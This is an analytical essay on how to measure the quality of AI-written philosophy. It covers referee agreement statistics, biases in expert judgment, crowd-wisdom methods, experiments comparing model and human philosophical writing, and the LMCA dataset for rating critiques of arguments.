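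Editors sometimes want referees who will disagree. In a survey of philosophy journals, 38% of editors gave some thought to choosing referees with differing viewpoints. If one referee is an expert on personal identity and the other on the logic of identity, the editor may learn more from different verdicts than from matching ones.

Löwe uses a simple model to show that referees can have a low kappa even if they catch every fatal flaw. In the model, two referees review 100 papers and both reject the 20 that are fatally flawed. Their verdicts on the 80 sound papers depend on taste, which the model treats as a coin toss, so they agree on about 40 of these and about 60 overall. Each referee accepts about 40 papers, so we would expect about 52 agreements by chance, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. Bornmann and colleagues found the same average for real referees.

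The model also gives the same kappa for two referees who spot only one fatal flaw in five and recommend every paper in which they don't find one. So a kappa of 0.17 fits both superb referees with different tastes and careless referees who are easy to please. A single "accept" or "reject" combines a judgment about whether the argument contains a serious error with one about whether the paper is interesting. An evaluator who wants to know which kind of referee is grading an AI's essays has to collect those judgments separately.

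### Order and framing effects in experts

A single grader can also be inconsistent. If a philosopher judges two cases differently depending on which one she reads first, her verdict partly reflects the order rather than the cases.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral scenarios affects their judgments in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They compared 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. In one scenario, somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, somebody can save the five by pushing a man into the trolley's path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing the man. The philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as the other two groups.

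Afterwards, the participants said whether they accepted some general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the scenarios. This is harder to excuse than the effect on single cases, because everybody had read the same scenarios by the time they were asked about the principle. In the single cases, someone who read about pushing first might reasonably have noticed something about diverting that she would otherwise have missed.

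In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested order effects again and added a framing effect, where people choose differently depending on how the same options are described. In the classic example, a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22% preferred the same programme when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

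Philosophers were no less vulnerable to a version of this problem than other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem well, said they already had a stable opinion, or reported expertise on the issue.

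These experiments tested what philosophers call the expertise defence. Earlier studies had found that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical cases. Defenders of intuitions replied that nobody would judge physics by the hunches of people who have never studied it, and that trained philosophers should do better. In *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), Timothy Williamson argued that it was up to the critics to show that training made no difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to showing this for the scenarios they tested.

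Later work is somewhat more favorable to expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople. That advantage is too small to make a panel of graders trustworthy.

A defender of philosophers as graders could still argue that grading an argument is a different skill from judging a trolley case. A philosopher with unreliable intuitions about pushing people off bridges may still notice immediately that an author has used "remember" in two senses. This seems to me true of much philosophical work, but the experiments did not test it.

 

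The precautions take little effort in any case. An evaluator can give each grader the essays in a different order, and can include a few essays twice, some weeks apart, to see how much each grader's marks change.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Averaging or majority voting works badly when only a minority of graders know something important. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a solution in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

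Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to get it wrong. So "no" gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

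Suppose 60% of a group choose answer A and 40% choose B, but the group predicted, on average, that 75% would choose A. A wins the vote, but it is 15 points less popular than predicted and B is 15 points more popular, so the method picks B.

To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would choose A if A were true and 60% would choose A if B were true, but no one knows which is true. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely will predict that 75% will choose A. Anyone who is unsure will predict something between 60% and 90%, so the average prediction must also lie between those two figures. If the actual vote for A is above the average prediction, it must be 90%, which means A is true. If it is below, as it is here, it must be 60%, which means B is true.

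This works only if people have a good idea of how the vote would go if each answer were true, and if the vote depends on which one is true. Neither assumption is safe for teletransportation. Nobody knows what percentage of philosophers would say "survival" if the traveller survived, or how different that percentage would be if the traveller died, and there is no record of past cases to learn from.

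Philosophers aren't good at predicting their colleagues' views. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 survey, and *What do philosophers believe?* (2013) reports that their beliefs about the profession's views were "quite inaccurate". An answer can therefore be surprisingly popular just because philosophers misjudge what their colleagues think.

Belief in God is an example. In 2020, 19% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, but theists were rarer in the leading departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with 2009. If philosophers in those departments based their predictions on their colleagues, they would guess too low. Theism would then be surprisingly popular, and the method would pick it because of where theists work.

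The method is more promising for narrow questions about an argument. Suppose graders have read a long paper by a model, and 60% answer A, "step 12 is fine", while 40% answer B, "step 12 equivocates". Graders who spotted the equivocation may well expect others to miss it, while graders who missed it have no reason to expect anyone to object. The minority's answer probably deserves a second look, and the evaluator can ask those graders to write down the two senses of the word so that everyone else can check.

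Some referees may soon be used to predicting whether other experts would agree with them. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell worries that referees too often recommend rejection merely because they can think of objections. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023), he suggests other questions for them to answer, including whether most other experts would share their verdict on how cogent the arguments are. A referee who answers no and explains what the other experts would miss gives the editor more information than a verdict alone.

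### What shared training does to agreement

The easiest way to get a high kappa is to choose graders who all studied with the same people. They will have learned the same views on which premises need a defence, which moves count as cheating and which questions are worth asking. Some of this is expertise, which makes their marks more accurate, and the rest is shared taste, but both raise kappa.

Löwe added shared taste to the model of the two referees. If the referees each spot only 10% of fatal flaws and their tastes are independent, their kappa is 0.002. If they agree 90% of the time about papers in which neither has found a flaw, it rises to 0.77, which is substantial by many textbooks' standards. The referees who never missed a flaw but had independent tastes had a kappa of only 0.17. In the version with shared taste, the referees would both recommend about 36% of the fatally flawed papers,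 but an editor who looked only at their agreement would think they were excellent referees.

Real philosophical schools can have this effect. Ross gives the example of "knowledge-first" epistemologists, who treat knowledge as basic and think it can't be analysed into simpler parts. Suppose five of them grade a model's paper that proposes a new analysis of knowledge. They might agree almost perfectly on a low mark, for the same familiar reasons. Yet more than half of the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question accepted or leaned towards some analysis of knowledge. If those philosophers are right, all five graders are wrong about the paper's central assumption, and adding five more from the same school would only make the result look more secure.

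In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) argue, partly from the history of *Mind*, a leading British journal, that peer review in philosophy journals has favoured some philosophical approaches over others. They accept that mainstream philosophers largely agree about how to do philosophy, but they don't think anyone has established that the mainstream approach reliably answers substantive philosophical questions. One can doubt their proposal that journals should relax their standards and still accept that agreement among mainstream philosophers is weak evidence for mainstream standards.

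It is unclear how much similar backgrounds raise agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the effects in the study were small. Belonging to the same philosophical school might matter far more than gender when the text under review attacks that school, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

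An evaluator can measure how much grades depend on a grader's school by recruiting graders from rival schools and calculating agreement within each school and between them. If knowledge-first epistemologists agree with each other about a paper but not with their opponents, the grade mostly reflects the school. If both groups independently object to the same step, shared training is a much less likely explanation. The evaluator can also plant errors in some of the papers, such as an invalid inference or a misquoted opponent, and count how many each grader finds. Because the evaluator knows what the planted errors are, this count doesn't depend on whether the graders agree.

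## How have philosophers judged writing by AI?

Most tests of AI philosophy have asked readers to say who wrote a text or which text they liked better. Both questions are easier to answer than whether the text is good. Few tests have planted errors in the texts or compared graders from rival schools of thought.

A text can pass as a philosopher's, be preferred by readers, or contain a good argument without doing all three. A model's reply about teletransportation could be indistinguishable from a professor's because the professor's reply was poor. Readers could prefer one reply to another because it is friendlier. And a paper could contain the best argument in the literature on personal identity, yet have punctuation so odd that readers can tell a model wrote it.

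### Picking out the real Dennett

The best-known early test used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the good ones. Judges saw the five answers to a question without labels and tried to choose Dennett's.

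Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary research participants, who were asked to identify the human philosopher's answer, scored close to chance.

Some of the experts' correct choices must have been lucky. Suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer, with probability *p*, or guesses evenly among all five. Then

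*p* + (1 − *p*)/5 = 0.51

so *p* is about 0.39. If experts could rule out one or two answers before guessing, they recognised even fewer than that.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, concludes from work like this that models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", particularly for readers who are not specialists. That conclusion goes too far, because the judges were looking for Dennett's answer rather than the best argument. A model trained on Dennett's books can pick up his favourite phrases and positions without being able to defend them. A model that argued better than Dennett would also have scored lower, because an argument he would never have thought of is easy to rule out.

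### Advice that the public preferred

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Members of the American public rated the advice without being told its source. On average, they found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

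The word "perceived" in the title matters because no ethicist checked the reasoning, and a reader who rates moral advice as "correct" may only be reporting agreement with it. Readers also have reasons to prefer agreeable text that are mostly unrelated to the argument. The result is good evidence that people will take moral advice from models seriously, which matters if many are asking for it. To learn whether the advice was well argued, a researcher could give the same unlabelled replies to a panel of ethicists and ask them to identify the weakest step in each.

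### "Boring", "bland" and "cowardly"

Philosophers were much less impressed when they talked to models themselves. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the first author interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments in the United States for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a philosophical topic of their choice. Everyone knew they were discussing a machine, so their judgments were not blind.

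Some of the philosophers thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or for getting to know a topic, but none was convinced that models could reliably help with the parts of their work that require critical thinking. They called the models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly".

The philosophers had two main complaints. The first was that models were too neutral and detached. A philosopher who asks a colleague whether the traveller survives teletransportation might hear "No, and I think your view commits you to something absurd". A neutral model would list considerations on each side, which gives the philosopher no position to argue against. The second was that models were servile, passive and incurious. They waited for instructions, which doesn't help someone who senses that something is wrong with a theory but can't yet say what. The philosophers wanted a conversation partner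 who would listen charitably but also advance ideas boldly.

Ye and colleagues attribute both complaints to models' lack of selfhood (memory, beliefs and consistency) and initiative (curiosity and a readiness to act unprompted). This explains why a model would be a poor colleague better than it explains why its writing would be poor. Someone reading a paper on personal identity, for example, doesn't need its author to remember earlier conversations. The interviews also concerned models from 2024 or earlier, and the complaints may partly reflect how companies chose to train them.

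More recent complaints are about the writing itself. In October 2026, Strohmaier described the sceptics' view that models produce underwhelming papers unless someone guides them throughout, and that they dwell on minor technical points. He had just reviewed a clearly AI-written computer science paper that overemphasised negligible details and left important information to the appendices. Such misplaced emphasis is a philosophical fault as well as a stylistic one, because readers can't tell which objection the author must answer to defend their view. But Strohmaier thinks the grating prose doesn't matter for the work he expects models to do, such as formalising published theories in bulk and searching for counterexamples to them.

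In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog ranks models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of PhD students. This is one person's impression, but it would be easy to test. An evaluator could set an exam question, mix the models' answers with answers from undergraduates and PhD students, and have examiners mark them without knowing who wrote which. The examiners would be judging quality, which participants in the Dennett experiment were not asked to do, and they would be people who mark philosophy for a living, unlike the participants in the newspaper experiment.

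### Bias or learning?

Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars over three years. They interviewed the scholars about AI's role in philosophical discussion and had them evaluate philosophical responses without telling them which came from a model. Weinberg describes the results in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026). The scholars were hostile to AI at first, then accepted it as an instrument, and finally criticized it on principle, appealing to understanding, embodiment and responsibility. As they gave models more credit for formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

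In interviews, the scholars consistently denied that AI had any philosophical standing, but when they rated responses without knowing the source, they credited AI responses with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. Meng and colleagues call this a failure of "expectation calibration", meaning that the scholars didn't update their beliefs about AI to match their own ratings of its work.

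Weinberg suggests that one possible explanation is that the scholars defensively shifted their standards. Meng and colleagues more charitably suggest that taking part in the study made the scholars think harder about what philosophy is. Weinberg suspects there may be some truth in both explanations.

Raising a standard can be a way of learning. Before 2020, anyone who could write three fluent pages on personal identity had almost certainly thought about it, so fluency was decent evidence of thought. Once a machine can write those pages in seconds, a sensible reader looks for other evidence. Similarly, a teacher who discovers that students have been memorising proofs will start to set unseen problems, and nobody considers the change unfair.

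The scholars' two sets of judgments are also less inconsistent than they look, because someone can find a response original and still deny that whatever produced it was doing philosophy. Embodiment and responsibility are properties of an author that a reader can't find on the page. If they are what makes thinking philosophical, no improvement in the text could meet the standard. That may be a reasonable view about authors, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether an objection to the amended rule about survival is good.

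The new standard is biased if people apply it only to machines. An evaluator could check for this by having philosophers write their standard down and then apply it to unlabelled papers by people. For example, some of Meng's participants valued the willingness to question one's own conceptual framework. If half of last year's journal articles also fail this requirement, the philosophers should either mark those articles down or drop it.

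Another check is to tell half the graders that a person wrote an essay and the other half that a model did, and to repeat this for many essays by both people and models. If the same essays average 62 out of 100 when graders believe a person wrote them and 55 when they believe a model did, the model label lowers the average by seven marks. Meng's study can't provide such an estimate because it had only 16 participants, and the models improved over the same three years in which the philosophers grew more familiar with them, so the two effects are hard to separate.

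### What a competition can show

The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more direct test of whether AI essays are good. Entrants could each submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. They could give the model some guidance, but they had to report how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The prize money is $6,000 for the top three essays and another $5,000 for creative methods.

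The advantages of this design are that experts will judge complete essays and that entrants have a reason to get the best work they can from the models. Most critics of AI philosophy have tried a few prompts and given up, so they may underestimate what a patient user can achieve.

However, the competition has no human essays for comparison. The judges know that every entry is mostly AI-generated, so if they call the winner "impressive", they may mean impressive for a machine. They could say it deserves publication in a good journal, but that would be their opinion, since they would not have compared it blind with human work.

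Choosing the best entries also makes the typical entry look better than it is. Suppose the marks for 200 essays follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The top mark will be about 77 on average, although most essays are mediocre.

Even the winner's mark is probably too high, because the essay that comes first is likely to have been lucky in its graders as well as good. If *r* is the reliability of the marks, the best estimate of an essay's true quality is, under standard assumptions,

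average + *r* × (mark − average)

If five graders agree about as well as grant reviewers do, their average mark has a reliability of 0.57. A winner who scored 77 would then have an estimated true quality of 50 + 0.57 × 27, or about 65. The competition's judges may agree much more than that, but with any realistic panel, the winning score would still tend to overstate quality.

An entrant could generate 500 drafts, read them all and submit only the best to the judges. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. If so, an entrant might pick out a winning essay they could never have written, and some of the credit would belong to their judgment. The reports on methods are therefore at least as valuable as the ranking. A commenter on the competition's announcement asked whether the winning methods would be general ways of making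 models better at philosophy or would merely patch weaknesses that AI companies are likely to fix anyway.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes an AI agent called Clips that had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and emailed him because it wanted to enter without a human. The rules require every entry to have a human "custodian" with a real name and email address, though they don't treat the custodian as the essay's author. An essay that nobody guided or chose from several drafts would be better evidence of what models can do than a polished winner, even if it were a worse essay.

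A strong winner would show that some combination of a model, a method and a person can produce an essay that leading philosophers value. That would be worth knowing, but users couldn't infer from it what to expect when they ask an ordinary question. To estimate that, the organisers could have the judges also mark a random sample of the entries or, better, of the drafts that entrants threw away.

A new prize may help supply the missing comparison. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which funds philosophy prizes, will run a one-off competition in the philosophy of mind in 2027 that permits AI assistance but doesn't require it. Authors must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI, or which model, as Weinberg reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (2026), so judges can't mark an essay down for being labelled as AI-assisted. If the foundation published the scores alongside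 what authors reported about their use of AI, readers could compare essays written with and without it. They would need to be cautious, because authors decide for themselves whether to use AI and whether their use counts as assistance, and better philosophers may make those choices differently from others.

### AI text in the journals

Journals have already judged some writing by AI, often without knowing it. Goldstein's article with Claude in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is the clearest known case of a journal knowingly accepting such work. Given how much Goldstein contributed, it shows only that a philosopher and a model can write a publishable paper together. It is also a single success, and nobody has published a count of failed attempts.

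Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, looked for AI text that journals may not have meant to accept. He ran a detector called MELD on papers from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large online archives. MELD is a neural network trained on texts known to be by people or by models, and it scores each small piece of a text by how closely it resembles either kind. Noichl set the threshold using papers from 2021 and 2022, which nearly all predate ChatGPT, so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the text from those years. In a sample of nearly 12,000 published papers, the flagged share of the text rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026.

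We can correct this figure for the detector's mistakes. If the detector catches a share *s* of AI text and wrongly flags a share *f* of human text, the true share of AI text is

(flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

MELD's developers report that it catches 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold, which would put the true share at about 11%. But they measured that detection rate on their own test set, and Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker on text from the newest models. If it caught only 70% of the AI text that philosophers now paste into their papers, the true share would be about 16%.

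The larger uncertainty is about what the detector finds, because Noichl counted any text that seemed to have been written by a model or passed through one. A philosopher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it may be counted along with one who gives a model a title and submits the output. The figure also depends on the choice of detector and threshold, as Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out. In addition, the source of his largest archive had only about a third of its 2026 records available.

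The 12% figure doesn't show how good AI writing is, because nobody knows how much AI text journals rejected. If AI wrote 12% of accepted papers but 30% of submissions, an AI-written paper would have only about a third of a human-written paper's chance of acceptance. If AI wrote only 5% of submissions, its papers would be more likely to be accepted than human ones.

It also doesn't show that referees can't recognise AI writing, since some may have noticed and not minded. A discussion at Daily Nous offers a little informal evidence of how well philosophers can spot it. Matthew Braham wrote that colleagues who took an online test with AI-written hotel reviews got between 53% and 66% right. Sam Duncan got 75% while half-watching a cartoon, but objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic. He thought a longer text on a subject that requires expertise would be a fairer test. Another commenter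 recalled that readers of a different post had immediately noticed its author's undisclosed use of AI.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped run the Dennett experiment, thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He argues that human authorship is evidence of quality. He also argues, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, that experts choose words in ways that reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. When they read a model's draft instead of writing their own, he says, they tend to go along with it and accept words that are only approximately right.

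In the teletransportation case, an approximate word can beg the question. A model's draft might say that "the traveller wakes up on Mars", which assumes that the traveller survives. A tired philosopher could easily approve this because it sounds like a harmless description of the machine. A philosopher writing from scratch would be more likely to stop at that point and write "the person on Mars". Schwitzgebel may well be right about this. To test it, some experts could write a passage themselves while others revise a model's draft, and readers who don't know which is which could mark every phrase that begs the question. The wider claim that human experts "think differently and better" than language models is harder to defend as a permanent rule, since models change every few months. Schwitzgebel doesn't want philosophers to stop using models in their writing altogether.

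Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. An anonymous logician disagreed, arguing that it still helps to know who the author is, because published papers vary greatly even at top journals and the author has usually thought about the topic much harder than the referees have. Miller accepted this for philosophers one already respects, but wasn't sure that a paper by an unknown human deserves more attention than one by an AI. That seems right, and it limits Schwitzgebel's argument considerably, because most of the evidence comes from knowing *which* human wrote the paper.

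Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication, because there is no public way to verify it. Editors would have to rely on pledges and on their sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust and undermine anonymous review. Pledges don't look promising, since another commenter cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed any help from AI.

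Patrick Lin thinks readers with too much to read can reasonably skip anything that involved AI, because one person using a model can produce objections faster than anyone can answer them. This could be a sensible way to manage a reading list even if every objection were decent. But an evaluator who adopted this policy would never find out which objections were good.

Other objections would stand even if the text were excellent. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) values philosophy as a route to psychological and social liberation, which involves thinking things through for oneself, and can't see how AI could contribute to that. Neither a model nor Parfit can do this thinking for someone else, but people still learn to think about personal identity by reading Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

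A commenter at Daily Nous had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers. Some of the reasoning was hard to follow, and the commenter had no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage would turn out to be coherent and worth the effort.

Graders who know that a model wrote an essay may give up on a difficult passage that contains a good argument, while graders who don't know may assume that a muddled passage is deep and give the model credit that human authors earned. To check whether a passage contains an argument, an evaluator can ask several readers to work through it separately and restate the argument in their own words. If they all give the same argument, it was probably in the text, but if each gives a different one, they may have supplied it themselves.

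## Can arguments be rated when conclusions cannot?

Philosophers who disagree about whether the traveller survives can still agree that the two-copies argument refutes the simple rule that anyone with an exact copy of the traveller's mind is the traveller. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this kind of agreement. They think philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and less a matter of opinion, especially when graders know exactly which position an argument attacks and what that position's defenders have already said.

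Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Alice proposes it and Bob objects. He could point to trolley cases, in which people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could argue that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. We can see that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the same infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant.

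Cooper and colleagues also point out that the two sides of an unsettled debate often agree that certain arguments are important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is some evidence that arguments can be rated, but two people can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it works. The dataset allows a closer check.

### What the raters marked

The September 2025 version contains 951 critiques, each an argument against one of 442 stated positions. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Of the positions, 168 came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

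Six people produced 1,458 ratings, but one of them, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Testing a model on this dataset therefore mostly means comparing it with one person's ratings.

The raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
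| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique bears on the position |
| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is well made in other ways |

Centrality and strength are meant as proportions. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique half refutes X, its strength is 0.5, and the product of the two, about 0.17, measures how much of the position it has refuted.

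The raters often couldn't agree on centrality or strength separately. One critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is that voters still have to think strategically. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They differed on what the attacked claim included. But multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall.

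### Two ways to score a model

To test a model, the researchers compare its ratings of the critiques with a human's. They measure the difference as a "loss", where 0 means perfect agreement.

Their weighted loss for a single critique uses the gap Δ between the human's score and the model's on each dimension:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

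The weights add up to 1, so the loss is never more than 1. If the human gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula changes to

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.5 |Δ clarity|

because a rater who can't tell what a critique is arguing can't say much about its strength.

The ranking loss uses only the overall scores and compares two critiques of the same position. Suppose the human gave critique *i* a higher score than critique *j*, so that *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ. The loss is

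- 0 if the model also puts *i* above *j*
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if the model puts *j* above *i*
- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/2 if the model scores them equally.

If a human scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 and a model ranks them in the opposite order, the model loses only 0.02, which is sensible because the human might have reversed them on another day. The researchers average this loss over all the pairs for a position, then over positions.

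They had good reason to look beyond simpler measures. Critiques received an average overall score of a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gave every critique that average. Squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so such a program can beat a model whose ratings are mostly good.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument is roughly:

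1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the position, both premises are factual, since one is about what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

According to Critique 1, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to Critique 3, the second premise is a moral claim in disguise, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three people rated both critiques, giving Critique 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and Critique 3 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

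Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave Critique 1 an overall score of 0.9. Its weighted loss against Cooper's ratings is:

| | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 | 1 × 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
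| **Total** | | | | **0.73** |

This is about three times the model's average loss of 0.242. The model confused reporting a moral belief with holding one. Someone who says that a child believes in Father Christmas has not said that Father Christmas exists. In the same way, the first premise could be true even if nobody ever ought to do anything. Claude's response acknowledged that the premise was "grammatically descriptive" but claimed that it "smuggles in normative content", and called this a well-known fallacy.

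The model's answer looks careful because it goes through the dimensions in order and gives a reason for each score, and it could easily persuade a reader who hadn't thought about the argument. Cooper and colleagues regard it as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. They found that prompts containing worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

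Cooper's score of 0 for correctness is debatable. Under the rubric, a 0 means that every statement in the critique is wrong, but Critique 1 correctly grants at the start that the argument is valid. Caspar Oesterheld gave the critique 0.2 for correctness. Using his ratings would reduce the loss only to 0.71, so the disagreement hardly matters here.

The ranking loss might not have penalized Claude's mistake of giving 0.9 to a worthless objection. If Claude had given Critique 3 a score of 0.95, it would have ranked the two critiques correctly and had a loss of 0. With a score of 0.85, it would have had the maximum loss of 1. So the ranking loss is useful for someone who wants a model to pick the best of several objections, and the weighted loss is useful for someone who wants to know whether a particular objection is any good.

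### How well the models did

On 856 pairs of critiques, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest ranking loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for a random ranking. A random ranking should have about half the maximum loss, so the maximum was about 0.35, and GPT-5's loss was a little less than a quarter of that. Claude Opus 4 had a loss of 0.099. Two of the smaller models did no better than chance.

Letting models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each pair with one version that reasoned this way and one that didn't. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and every difference was smaller than the margin of error on the individual scores. The researchers guess that companies mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and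 that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

The human raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. The table compares weighted losses against her first ratings:

| Rater | Critiques rated | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The choice of critiques may have made the models look somewhat worse than they would on an ordinary sample. The researchers had models generate many critiques, then selected ones on which the best model judges disagreed, so the dataset overrepresents cases that are hard for models.

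These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models on a larger version of the dataset, now called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the new score is the correlation between the model's overall scores and the average of the experts' scores, multiplied by 100. A correlation isn't affected if a model is too generous by the same amount every time, which avoids one of the problems with squared error.

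Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The best models still scored well below that in August, but scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to start approaching the limit in about a year. The highest published figure, 73.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, doesn't measure how well it judges arguments, because it is for an index that is 60% LMCA and also includes a test of logical consistency and a set of decision theory problems with correct answers. The researchers ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort, so the results don't show whether extra reasoning now helps.

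### Eight hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement between raters would remain after discussion. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only in response to a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

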